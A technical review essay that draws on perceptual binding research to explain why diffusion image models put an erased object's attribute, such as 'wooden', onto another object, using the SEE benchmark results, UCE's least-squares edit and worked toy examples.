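# What binding errors in perception predict about attribute leakage when model concepts are removed

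## Binding, concept erasure and attribute leakage: the background

When engineers edit an image-generating model so that it can no longer draw benches, and then ask it for a wooden bench and a bird, it may draw a wooden bird. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and measurements suggesting that such errors become more common after an edit. This is a case of attribute leakage, in which one object's attribute, such as its colour, size or material, appears on another object.

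People make a similar mistake. After a very brief glimpse of several coloured shapes, they sometimes report a colour that was there, but on the wrong shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied these errors for decades, and the question is what their findings predict about the wooden bird. The bird might be wooden because the edit removes the bench but leaves "wooden" behind, because the edit damages the model's ability to match attributes with objects, or because the model represents benches and other things in overlapping ways.

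### The binding problem

Binding means keeping track of which features belong to which object. Suppose an observer sees a card with a red square and a blue circle, and lists its features as red, blue, square and circle. A card with a blue square and a red circle would produce the same list, so even an accurate list doesn't show which card the observer saw. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses an older name for this ambiguity, the "superposition catastrophe". It occurs when a network represents several objects at once by activating features they share, and loses track of which features belong to which object.

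*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a definition. Its feature code F has one entry for each feature, set to 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. Its object code O has one entry for each possible object, meaning a particular combination of features. F can be worked out from O, but not the other way round. Two colours and two shapes allow four different objects, and a feature code with all four entries at 1 fits seven different sets of them. An observer who knows that the card holds exactly two objects still has two candidate sets, and needs one more bit of information to choose between them if they are equally likely.

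The binding information in a representation Z is then the mutual information I(O; Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. Part of that amount comes from the features alone. Subtracting it gives the conditional measure:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

A representation that contains only a list of features scores zero on this measure, however accurate the list is. The wooden bird is the same type of failure, because the prompt included wood and the model's only error was applying it to the wrong object.

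Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a binding problem. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that visual neurons respond to several features at once, so the brain never separates an object's features and has no need to recombine them. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, responds with displays that cause systematic binding errors. In one display, red dots drift one way and green dots the other in the centre of the screen, and the directions are reversed at the edges. People who look near the centre can see all the red dots moving the same way, so the edges appear to have the centre's pairing of colour and direction. The dispute is more about the brain's mechanisms than about the errors, which a comparison with image models relies on. Scholte and de Haan accept that experiments found more binding errors when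 people divided their attention.

### How a text-to-image model turns a prompt into a picture

Saha and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion models, which use a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The design's main parts are a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder, usually a network called CLIP trained on millions of images paired with text, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *TIE* (2026), a study of such encoders, explains that each embedding reflects the token itself and the tokens before it, but not those after it. In "a wooden bench and a bird", the embedding of "wooden" therefore carries no information about the bench. The embeddings of "bench" and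 "bird" can both carry information about wood, because both words come later, so wood can influence the picture through more than one embedding.

To save computation, the model works on a small grid of numbers that represents the image in compressed form. Its denoising network was trained on compressed images with noise mixed in, along with their captions, and learned to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with a grid of random noise, estimates the noise in it, removes some, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps. At each step it usually makes one estimate with the prompt and another with empty text, then exaggerates the difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely. The decoder then expands the finished grid into a full-size image.

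The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention, the step at which each image location draws information from the tokens of the prompt. The network computes a query vector for every location, and a key vector and a value vector for every token. It then compares queries with keys:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K contain the queries and keys, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The entry of M in row i and column j is the weight that location i gives to token j, and the weights at each location add up to one. The output at each location is the weighted average of the token values.

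Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Imagen, a Google model, and found that the pixels of a bear correlate with the word "bear" and that the early denoising steps fix the layout. When they changed a prompt from a bicycle to a car but forced the network to reuse the bicycle's attention weights at every step, the requested car came out as a bicycle. Attention weights evidently determine much of what appears where in an image.

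For such a model, binding largely means applying "wooden" where the bench is and not where the bird is. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it compares each location with "wooden" and with "bench" separately, and the model has to learn to make the two matches agree. Even unedited models often fail at this. *TIE* separates two such failures: concept loss, where a requested object does not properly appear, and concept confusion, where an attribute goes to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues' unedited model already put the attribute on the wrong object in roughly a third of their tests, so the effect to explain is mainly the increase after erasure.

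Many newer models add a second text encoder, T5, trained on language alone. *ORCA* (2026), which presents a method for improving compositional accuracy, notes that these models still bind attributes to the wrong objects. It argues that the text encoder preserves which adjective goes with which noun, but in a form that the image side does not use well. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), Flux, a recent model of this kind, has no separate cross-attention layer, although its combined attention maps still vary linearly with the text embeddings. Findings about leakage in Stable Diffusion may or may not carry over to these models.

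### What concept erasure is for, and how it works

Developers train image models on huge collections of pictures from the internet, so the models can reproduce copyrighted styles, sexual images or the faces of real people. Developers can filter the finished pictures, but users can get around the filters. Concept erasure instead edits the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, distinguish it from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Researchers also erase harmless everyday objects, such as benches, because automatic detectors can recognize them reliably, which makes success and side effects easy to count.

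Most methods need an anchor, the replacement concept or empty text to which the edit redirects the erased concept. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into three families:

- Closed-form edits calculate new weights directly, usually for the cross-attention layers, by finding the matrix W that minimizes ‖W·c(erased) − W₀·c(anchor)‖², where W₀ is the old matrix and c stands for a text embedding.
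- Fine-tuning methods train the model further, in many small steps, until its noise estimate for the erased concept matches the original model's estimate for the anchor.
- Inference-time methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates the image, for example by altering the prompt's embeddings or blocking certain internal activations.

The boundaries between these families are not sharp. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) also lists pruning, which deletes the neurons that respond to a concept, and hybrids that add small modules to the network. Leakage may depend less on the family than on what the edit targets. The two objectives above target the embedding of the erased concept, typically a noun, and neither contains a term for an adjective in front of it.

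Xie and colleagues point out that concept erasure rests on the assumption that the model keeps its concepts at least partly separate, so that an edit can suppress one and spare the rest. Whether that is true depends on how the model encodes them.

### Factorized codes, conjunctive codes and overlapping concepts

A factorized code represents each feature independently of the object that carries it. A conjunctive code has a distinct pattern for each combination of features. With two colours and two shapes, the difference looks like this:

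| Scene | Active in a factorized code | Active in a conjunctive code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | red, square | red-square |
| Red square and blue circle | red, blue, square, circle | red-square, blue-circle |
| Blue square and red circle | red, blue, square, circle | blue-square, red-circle |

The last two scenes have the same factorized code but different conjunctive codes. Conjunctive coding therefore solves the binding problem, but it needs many more patterns. Saha and colleagues' test set, for example, combines 79 objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. The prompt may leave out any of these attributes, so there are 5,056 possible descriptions. A conjunctive code would need a pattern for each description, while a factorized code needs only 88, with one for each object and one for each attribute value. A factorized code can also represent new combinations.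 Greff and colleagues add that features specific to one object make objects hard to compare, since the pattern for a red square doesn't show that it shares a colour with a red circle.

A system can have some of both. *The Importance of Being Relevant*, a review of binding research, describes Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that the brain has fixed bindings for familiar things like faces and letters, and uses attention to help make temporary ones for new combinations. Another way is to give every object its own copy of a factorized code, which Greff and colleagues call a slot. The image grid inside a diffusion model is similar, because each location has its own set of features. The model can represent "wooden" separately at each location, so a factorized "wooden" doesn't cause a binding error as long as the model's attention delivers it to the right place.

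The word "entangled" causes trouble here, because the literature uses it in two senses. For researchers who study representations, as Greff and colleagues do, a disentangled code is a factorized one, so an entangled code mixes features together, as conjunctive coding does. In work on erasure, the word more often refers to two concepts that share space inside the model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, use it in this second sense. They collect the cross-attention activations that occur when a model draws a given concept, treat them as a region in a high-dimensional space, widen every region by a small margin, and define an overlap coefficient:

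κ = (volume of the target's region shared with other concepts) / (volume of the target's region)

A κ of zero means that the concept shares none of its region with other concepts. Their estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are 0.81 for horse, which shares most of its region with concepts such as donkey and mare, and 0.27 for castle. From here on, "conjunctive code" refers to the first sense and "concept overlap" to the second. A model can have either without the other. It might have a special pattern for wooden benches that is far from every other concept, or it might encode colour and shape separately and still place horses next to donkeys.

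### Three explanations for the wooden bird

The simplest explanation is that an attribute stays active in the model after the object it described has been removed. The edit redirects "bench" but not "wooden", so the model applies "wooden" to whatever object remains. Greff and colleagues hold that the features of a properly represented object should act as a unit and disappear together when the object's representation does. A model that met this standard would draw an ordinary bird. The explanation predicts leakage only when the prompt gives the erased object an attribute, and no new errors when the prompt doesn't mention that object.

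It is incomplete, however, because it doesn't explain why a left-over attribute would move to the bird. At the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), Seda Karakose-Akbiyik and Alfonso Caramazza described a patient with neglect, a disorder of attention after brain damage. The patient could report the colour, orientation and location of shapes without being aware of the shapes themselves. The colour was still perceived without its object, but it did not obviously become attached to another one.

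If binding damage is the explanation, the edit harms the model's general ability to assign attributes correctly, perhaps because it changes weights that every prompt passes through. This can be tested with a prompt unrelated to benches, such as a red cup and a blue plate. If the edited model swaps those colours more often than the original did, it has lost some of its ability to bind. A left-over attribute cannot be the cause, since the edit removed none of the concepts in that prompt.

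The concept overlap explanation attributes the errors to the model's geometry. An edit that moves the activations for "bench" also moves whatever shares their region, so the model draws related things less reliably. This predicts more errors for a chair or a sofa than for a bird, so the wooden bird is a slightly awkward example of it. Overlap might even reduce leakage in some cases. If "wooden" shares much of its region with "bench" because so many benches are wooden, erasing "bench" could also weaken "wooden", and a less typical attribute such as "rubber" would then leak more than "wooden" does. A single edit could easily involve a mixture of the three explanations, so the useful evidence is the pattern of errors across prompts.

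Experiments on people and monkeys can suggest which error patterns to look for in a model, but similar errors do not show a shared mechanism. The tasks run in opposite directions, since an observer goes from a picture to a description and an image model from a description to a picture. People and models may also encode features differently. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported at the same symposium that human visual areas encode colour and form largely independently, whereas networks trained to recognize objects encode them more and more conjunctively from layer to layer. Arnold goes further and suggests that the architecture of such networks may be mostly irrelevant to human vision. Predictions borrowed from perception therefore have to be tested on edited models before they are used to explain how those models behave.

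## Wooden birds after benches are erased

The wooden bird example comes from Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), a benchmark that Saha and colleagues built to test what else changes when an edit removes an object from a model. Its leakage test provides the most direct evidence that erasure causes attributes to appear on the wrong object.

### The benchmark

Saha and colleagues took their 79 objects from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and grouped them into 11 superclasses such as vehicle, furniture and animal. Their descriptions of these objects draw on three sizes (small, medium and large), three colours (red, green and blue) and three materials (wooden, rubber and metallic). There are 64 descriptions per object, or 5,056 in total. Each model generated four images per description, or 20,224 images, using the same random seeds as the other models.

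They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods. UCE and RECE are closed-form edits to the cross-attention layers. MACE is designed to remove many concepts at once, and SPM adds a small adapter to the network. ESD and AdvUnlearn fine-tune the model, and AdvUnlearn also trains it to resist prompts meant to bring the concept back. An earlier version of the paper covered only UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM, as does the current appendix, which repeats the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

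There were too many images to inspect by eye, so four other models verified them. CLIP compares an image with a list of text labels. Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2 answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a traffic light in the image?"

The 5,056 descriptions name one object each, so they cannot reveal leakage. To test for it, Saha and colleagues used prompts of the form "an image of a/an [attribute] [erased object] and a/an [preserved object]", such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". The verifiers then checked each image for a wooden bench and a wooden bird, both of which would be rare after a perfect edit.

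### How often the attribute leaked

According to CLIP, the unedited model put the attribute on the preserved object in 35% of images, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. The table gives CLIP's figures in per cent, with the methods in order of leakage.

| Model | Attribute on erased object | Attribute on preserved object | Preserved concepts drawn (separate test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
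| Unedited | 92.2 | 35.0 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 31.6 | 52.1 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 24.4 | 57.3 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 29.3 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5 | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.9 | 60.9 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 33.0 | 61.1 | 53.3 |

The last column comes from the single-object prompts, and shows how often the model still drew things that the edit should have left alone.

Leakage rose by 17 percentage points for UCE and by 26 for SPM. The other three verifiers gave similar results, with about 36% for the unedited model and 53% to 62% for the edited ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 matched version 1.4 to within half a point for each of the four methods, less than the variation Saha and colleagues report for a single model.

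Leakage in the unedited model was mostly sharing. CLIP detected the attribute on its proper object in 92% of images and on the other object in 35%, so at least 27% of images must have had it on both. Wood typically spread to the bird while the bench stayed wooden, whereas in a swap the bench would have lost it.

The appendix splits CLIP's leakage figures by type of attribute:

| Attribute type | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM |
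| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 55.3 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Colour | 20.4 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Material | 30.2 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 60.3 |

Colour leakage rose by 25 to 30 points after editing, more than doubling under every method. Size leakage rose by only 11 to 21 points, from 55% before any edit. Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks most, which is true of the final level. UCE's average is low only because of size and material, since it leaked slightly more on colour than the other three methods.

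Size is also the hardest attribute to interpret. A donut in a picture looks large mainly because it fills a lot of space, and if the couch beside it disappears, the donut may take up more of the frame. That would count as leakage of "large" even if the word had no influence on the donut. Colour and material are better evidence, because extra space alone would not change either one.

### Where the attention went

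Saha and colleagues plotted the cross-attention weights of the attribute words. In the unedited model, the weights for "wooden" were highest on the bench. After the edits, they were highest on the bird, and the images showed a wooden bird.

A stranger example used the prompt "an image of a large couch and a donut", with edits meant to remove the couch. Couches were among the three hardest objects to erase, and the verifiers still found a large couch in 58% to 68% of images, down from 91%. Yet the attention for "large" moved to the donut, and CLIP detected a large donut in 74% to 83% of images, up from 32%. Under every method, more than a third of the images must have contained both a large couch and a large donut.

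The left-over attribute explanation fits many of these images poorly, because it requires the attribute to have lost its object and the couch was still there and still large. Size is a poor attribute for testing this, as noted, but extra room explains the donut's growth less easily when the couch still takes up part of the picture.

The edit may have weakened the link between the word "couch" and the region where the couch appears, without removing the couch. Saha and colleagues report another result that fits this explanation. In an unedited model, the attention for an object's word is concentrated when the object appears and diffuse when it doesn't. They found the reverse in edited models. When an erased object appeared despite the edit, the attention for its word was scattered over irrelevant parts of the image, and when the edit worked, the attention stayed concentrated. If "couch" no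 longer picks out the couch's region, the model has little to attach "large" to. That would be a binding failure, though perhaps limited to couches. Nobody has tested this directly.

The attention maps cover only a handful of examples, and they show where a word's weight went but not whether that shift caused the wooden bird.

Two of the paper's illustrations suggest that the remaining object may be moving to the attribute's location. After "couch" was removed, the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" produced two blue potted plants. After "vehicle" was removed, "a blue vehicle and a chair" produced two blue chairs. The model may have kept a place in the layout for something blue and filled it with the only object left in the prompt. This can't fully explain the images, because only one of the two chairs should then be blue. But a verifier that checks only for a blue chair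 would count movement of either the object or the attribute as leakage.

### Erased objects that return and neighbours that disappear

The rest of the benchmark shows how imprecise these edits are. Erasing "bird" stops the models from drawing "a bird", but they often still draw "a red bird". Across all descriptions of an erased object, even RECE left the object visible in about 23% of images. The edits work less well on broad concepts. After "vehicle" was erased, the models still drew bicycles. For eight of the 11 superclasses, prompts that named a member of the class got around the edit roughly 80% of the time or more.

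The edits also damage concepts that they should preserve. Erasing "cup" cut the success rate for "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47% on CLIP. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of over 100 concepts, also found that erasure suppresses and distorts related concepts that were not its target.

When the target of the edit includes an adjective, the model can also lose the ability to apply that adjective to other objects. The models that had lost "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair, and a model that had lost "red car" drew a white bus when the prompt asked for a red one. This is the opposite of leakage, because the attribute is missing from an object that should have it. It fits the idea that an edit aimed at "couch" alone leaves "blue" intact and able to attach to another object. It fits less well with the models' failure to draw a red clock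 after the removal of "large bed", since "red clock" shares no word with that target.

Saha and colleagues also tried to stop prompts like "red bird" from producing an erased object by erasing all 63 described variants of the object too. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better than erasing them together. Models still drew couches after every kind of couch was erased at once. Saha and colleagues did not report whether erasing variants one at a time also reduces attribute leakage.

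### Does stronger erasure cause more leakage?

Saha and colleagues conclude that effective erasure increases leakage. The comparison before and after editing supports this conclusion, since all six methods removed the target from most images and increased leakage.

The comparison between methods gives no sign of a general trade-off in which methods that erase more also leak more. RECE erases the most but has the second-lowest leakage, while SPM erases the least and leaks the most. Across the six methods, the correlation between how often the target survives and how often its attribute leaks is about 0.13, whereas a trade-off would make it negative. Without UCE, the correlation is about 0.9, so weaker erasers tended to leak more among the other five. Five or six methods are too few to establish a general rule.

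SPM left the bench in place most often, but it also produced the most wooden birds. If leakage came only from attributes that had lost their objects, SPM would have produced fewer.

The scores for drawing preserved concepts match leakage far better. On all four verifiers, ranking the six methods from least to most leakage gives the same order as ranking them from best to worst at drawing preserved concepts, and on CLIP the correlation is about −0.99. Missing objects can't explain this pattern, because an image without a bird can't contain a wooden one, so they would lower leakage. SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn have such similar scores that their order could be chance, and UCE's large lead accounts for much of the correlation. Still, leakage seems more closely related to collateral damage than to success at erasing.

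Binding damage would produce that pattern, but so would anything else that causes a blunt edit to do several kinds of harm at once. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) reports that aggressive erasure often harms composition on neutral prompts too, which makes binding damage more plausible here.

Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) provide the best further test of the trade-off in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They ran SEE on Semantic Surgery, an inference-time method that subtracts the erased concept's direction from the prompt's embeddings, and on HGSS, their extension of it. Semantic Surgery left the target and its attribute in 80% of the leakage images and put the attribute on the preserved object in 82%, so it erased less and leaked more than any of the six methods above. HGSS left the target in 41% of images and leaked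 in 38%, close to the unedited model's 35%.

HGSS adds two components to Semantic Surgery. One uses a dictionary of word relations and other evidence to decide which words in the prompt refer to the target. The other adjusts the embeddings during the early denoising steps, so that the remaining adjectives keep the same attention pattern as their nouns. Dai and colleagues also tested the components separately:

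| Version | Attribute on erased object | Attribute on preserved object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic Surgery | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| With word selection only | 35.2 | 42.4 |
| With attention adjustment only | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| With both (HGSS) | 41.4 | 38.3 |

The version with word selection only shows that two edits can erase a target almost equally well but leak at very different rates. It removed the target about as well as SPM did (35% of images against 33%) but leaked in 42% of images instead of 61%. Most of the improvement came from choosing better what to remove, and comparatively little from the component that protects bindings.

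Dai and colleagues switched off a visual feedback step from the original Semantic Surgery, which may have made it look worse. HGSS also scored only 30% for drawing preserved concepts, on prompts that Dai and colleagues constructed differently from Saha and colleagues'. Some of HGSS's low leakage could therefore come from birds that never appeared. But Semantic Surgery scored just 31% on the same measure and leaked in 82% of images, so missing birds probably explain only part of the difference in leakage.

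### Controls that would separate the explanations

Saha and colleagues designed the leakage test to separate the effect of erasure from the ordinary errors of diffusion models. Running the unedited model on the same prompts gives a baseline, but that model still has a bench to attach the wood to. A fairer comparison would give it the attribute without the noun, for example by replacing "bench" with a blank padding token and keeping "wooden". If it then drew wooden birds in 55% or 60% of images, the left-over attribute would be enough to explain the effect, without supposing that the edit had damaged anything else. If the rate stayed near 35%, the left-over attribute would be a minor factor at most. The test would take little extra work, since HGSS already re-encodes each prompt with padding in place of the words to be removed, although Dai and colleagues use this to guide the edit and not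 as a control.

The results also need splitting by whether the object really vanished. Let T be the share of images in which the verifier finds a wooden bench, and L the share in which it finds a wooden bird. The leakage rate among images without a wooden bench must then lie between these limits:

(L − T) / (1 − T) and L / (1 − T)

The published averages put this rate between 30% and 76% for UCE, and between 42% and 91% for SPM. The left-over attribute explanation predicts a rate near the top of these ranges, while the couch example suggests a lower one. Even a split on this basis would be imperfect, because the verifiers checked for a wooden bench, not for any bench. An image with a metal bench and a wooden bird would count as a successful erasure, even though it might be a swap. Saha and colleagues have the images, so they could settle this by asking the verifiers one more question.

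The results also depend on the verifiers, which must be good at binding to detect a binding error, and CLIP is not. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP could match images of two objects to the correct caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. It was right 56% of the time on one dataset, and 51% and 50% on two others, when guessing would give 50% on each. CLIP might therefore detect a wooden bird in an image of a wooden bench next to an ordinary bird. This bias should inflate the unedited model's figure most, since its images nearly always contain the bench. If so, the true increase after editing would be larger than the measured one. But a half-erased bench could leave planks and posts around the bird, which would inflate the figures after editing.

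It is reassuring that the three question-answering verifiers agree, but they could share a bias, since "Is there a wooden bird in the image?" suggests the answer. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for unedited models, avoids suggesting the answer. Its software finds each object, crops it out of the image, and asks an open question such as "what color is the bird?" A missing object scores zero. Applied to SEE's images, this procedure would prevent the bench's wood from affecting the judgement about the bird, and would distinguish an ordinary bird from a missing one.

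The leakage prompt names only one object besides the bench, so if "wooden" transfers to another named object, it has to be the bird. A prompt with three objects, such as "a wooden bench, a bird and a chair", would show whether the attribute transfers to the next noun, the object most like the erased one, or whichever object takes the bench's place in the picture. More frequent transfer to the chair would point to concept overlap. Giving the bird its own material would also help. In "a wooden bench and a rubber bird", a leftover "wooden" would conflict with "rubber", whereas SEE's prompts never specify the bird's material, so the model has to fill it in.

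Word order matters too. SEE's template always puts the preserved object last, so the embedding of "bird" may already contain information from "wooden" before cross-attention begins. That can't happen in "a bird and a wooden bench", because "wooden" comes after "bird". If reversing the prompt made most of the wooden birds disappear, much of the leakage would come from the text encoder.

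## How an edit removes a noun and leaves its adjective

Of the six methods that Saha and colleagues tested, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) leaked the least. It is also the easiest to follow, because the whole edit is one matrix formula. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced it in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) to change many concepts at once in under a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and works on any model with linear cross-attention projections.

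### The edit as a least-squares problem

In cross-attention, two matrices convert each token's embedding c into a key, W_k·c, and a value, W_v·c. UCE changes these two matrices and leaves the text encoder and the rest of the denoising network as they were. UCE calculates the change the same way for both matrices, so W can stand for either, and W₀ for its original version.

The engineer supplies a set E of concepts to erase, an anchor for each, and a set P of concepts to preserve, which may be empty. Each erased concept c gets a target output v* = W₀·a, where a is the anchor's embedding. For an artist's style the anchor might be "art", and for nudity it is empty text. UCE then looks for the W that minimizes

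Σ_E ‖W·c − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·c − W₀·c‖²

The first sum is small when the erased concepts produce their anchors' outputs, and the second when the preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W (Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P c·cᵀ) = Σ_E v*·cᵀ + Σ_P W₀·c·cᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the new matrix:

W = (Σ_E v*·cᵀ + Σ_P W₀·c·cᵀ) (Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P c·cᵀ)⁻¹

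The inverse exists only if the embeddings in E and P together span the whole embedding space, which a short list of concepts can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one preservation term for every coordinate direction. Together, these terms penalize any change to W. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which presents a variant that produces a sparse matrix, notes that they also help preserve other concepts.

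When a concept has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the anchor's last token. To erase objects, Gandikota and colleagues used the bare name, such as "French Horn", and left P empty. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased one in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2%, while its accuracy on the others stayed just under 80%. The evaluation covered whole objects, so it couldn't have detected a leftover attribute, such as the wood in a wooden bird.

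### Which tokens carry the wood

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, reads from left to right. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write this rule as a mask that the encoder adds to its own attention scores:

M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so token i receives no information from later tokens, and "wooden" has the same embedding in "a wooden bench" as in "a wooden spoon". Information from "wooden" can reach "bench", "bird" and the end marker. It can also reach the padding tokens that fill the prompt up to a fixed length, because CLIP does not mask them, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out.

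Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 prompts that named two animals, such as "a cat and a dog". The model drew only the first animal in 46% of images and only the second in 20%. When they replaced the second animal's embedding with one computed without the first animal in the prompt, the ratio between these two outcomes fell from 2.3 to about 1.5. In another test, they hid every word of the prompt from the denoising network and left only the start, end and padding tokens. The model still drew at least one of the animals, or a mixture of them, in 96% of images. An adjective can evidently affect the image in several ways, and editing one noun doesn't prevent them.

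*TIE* looks for where in CLIP an adjective and its noun become linked. Hiding the attribute word from the other tokens at the encoder's first layer had a large effect on the picture. The attention between two words at that layer is also a weak sign of whether they belong together. After correction for the distance between the words, it scored about 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

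### A toy edit

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the algebra. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the first for "bench" and the second for "wooden". The embedding of "wooden" is w = (0, 1). The embedding of "bench" in "a wooden bench" also partly encodes "wooden", so let it be n = (1, 0.5).

The edit has to move the output for n by r = v* − W₀·n, the full displacement from bench to anchor. Many changes to W would do that, and the smallest is

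ΔW = r·nᵀ / (n·n)

Nobody asked for a change to "wooden", but the new matrix also multiplies w:

ΔW·w = r × (n·w) / (n·n) = r × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 r

"Wooden" moves by 40% of the full displacement. UCE's penalty on changing W adds a constant to the denominator, so both words move less, but "wooden" still moves 40% as far as "bench".

Now suppose the engineer computes the edit from the word "bench" alone, so the target, b = (1, 0), has no wood component. Then b·w = 0, so the shift is 0 and the edit leaves "wooden" unchanged.

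The two cases correspond to different requests. Because UCE edits the last token, a request to erase "wooden bench" edits something like n, while a request to erase "bench" edits something like b. Saha and colleagues saw both outcomes. After "blue couch" was removed, the models could no longer draw a blue chair, as we would expect if the edit had damaged "blue". When only "couch" was removed, the blue appeared on a potted plant. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the embeddings of two words are seldom exactly perpendicular, so most edits probably fall between these cases.

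The second case has a further consequence. The engineer computed the edit from b, but the user's prompt contains n, the version of "bench" with wood in it. Its output after the edit is

W·n = W₀·a + 0.5 W₀·w

The edit has replaced the bench with the anchor, but the wood remains at half strength. The edit also turns any trace of bench in the embedding of "bird" into a trace of the anchor and leaves any trace of wood. So "wooden" still affects the picture through its own token, the redirected noun and the nouns after it.

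### A toy attention step

Removing "bench" from the prompt increases the weight of "wooden" at the image location where the bench would have been. Suppose the scores there, which are also invented, are 2 for "wooden", 3 for "bench" and 1 for "bird". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 24%, 67% and 9%. Without "bench", the weights for "wooden" and "bird" rise to 73% and 27%.

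Real edits redirect the token rather than delete it. The redirected "bench" still has a key, now close to the anchor's, and still takes a share of the attention. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical case where its score falls from 3 to 1. The last two rows are for a location on the bird, where the scores are 1, 1 and 3.

| Location | State of "bench" | "wooden" | "bench" | "bird" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
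| Bench's place | Intact | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Bench's place | Deleted | 73% | none | 27% |
| Bench's place | Redirected | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Bird's place | Intact | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Bird's place | Deleted | 12% | none | 88% |

Where the bench would have been, "wooden" goes from a minor influence to the main one, and "bird" is the only noun left to determine a shape, so a wooden bird there would be unsurprising. Almost nothing changes at the bird's location, because "bench" had little weight there. Removing the noun is therefore a much better explanation for a wooden bird in the bench's place than for wood spreading to a bird elsewhere.

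This could explain only one of the two blue chairs that Saha and colleagues saw after "vehicle" was removed. The other may be blue because the embedding of "chair", which comes after "blue", carries some of the colour, or because the denoising network spreads the colour from one region to another.

The toy step also has no padding tokens and holds the scores fixed, whereas a real model recomputes them at every denoising step from an image that contains less and less of the bench.

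### Misassigned attributes before any edit: the evidence up to 2024

Unedited models also put attributes on the wrong objects. Early research into why used Stable Diffusion and looked mainly at attention. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged each word's cross-attention weights to the size of the image and summed them over all layers and denoising steps. The resulting map for each word showed which parts of the image it influenced most. The maps for nouns matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects reasonably well.

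The adjectives' maps were too broad. In images from 1,000 ordinary captions, an adjective's map covered 78% of its noun's map on average, but 38% of the adjective's map lay outside the noun's. Their overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) was 51%, only slightly above the 48% for pairs of unrelated words.

Tang and colleagues then fixed the layout of a scene and changed only the word "rusty" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The shed turned grey when the new word was "metallic" and wooden when it was "wooden". The shovel was still there, so an attribute can spread to another object even when its own object remains. They add that this isn't always a mistake, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed.

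Attention maps show a correlation, and *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) went further by changing the maps with a method called SynGen. SynGen first parses the prompt to match each adjective to its noun. Then, during the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, it adjusts the unfinished image so that each adjective's map overlaps more with its own noun's map and less with the maps of other words. It doesn't change the model's weights.

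Human raters counted how many attributes ended up on something they didn't belong to:

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With SynGen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pairs, such as a coloured object and an animal | 68.6% | 23.8% |
| Prompts with several unusual modifiers | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Captions with at least two colours | 27.2% | 14.4% |

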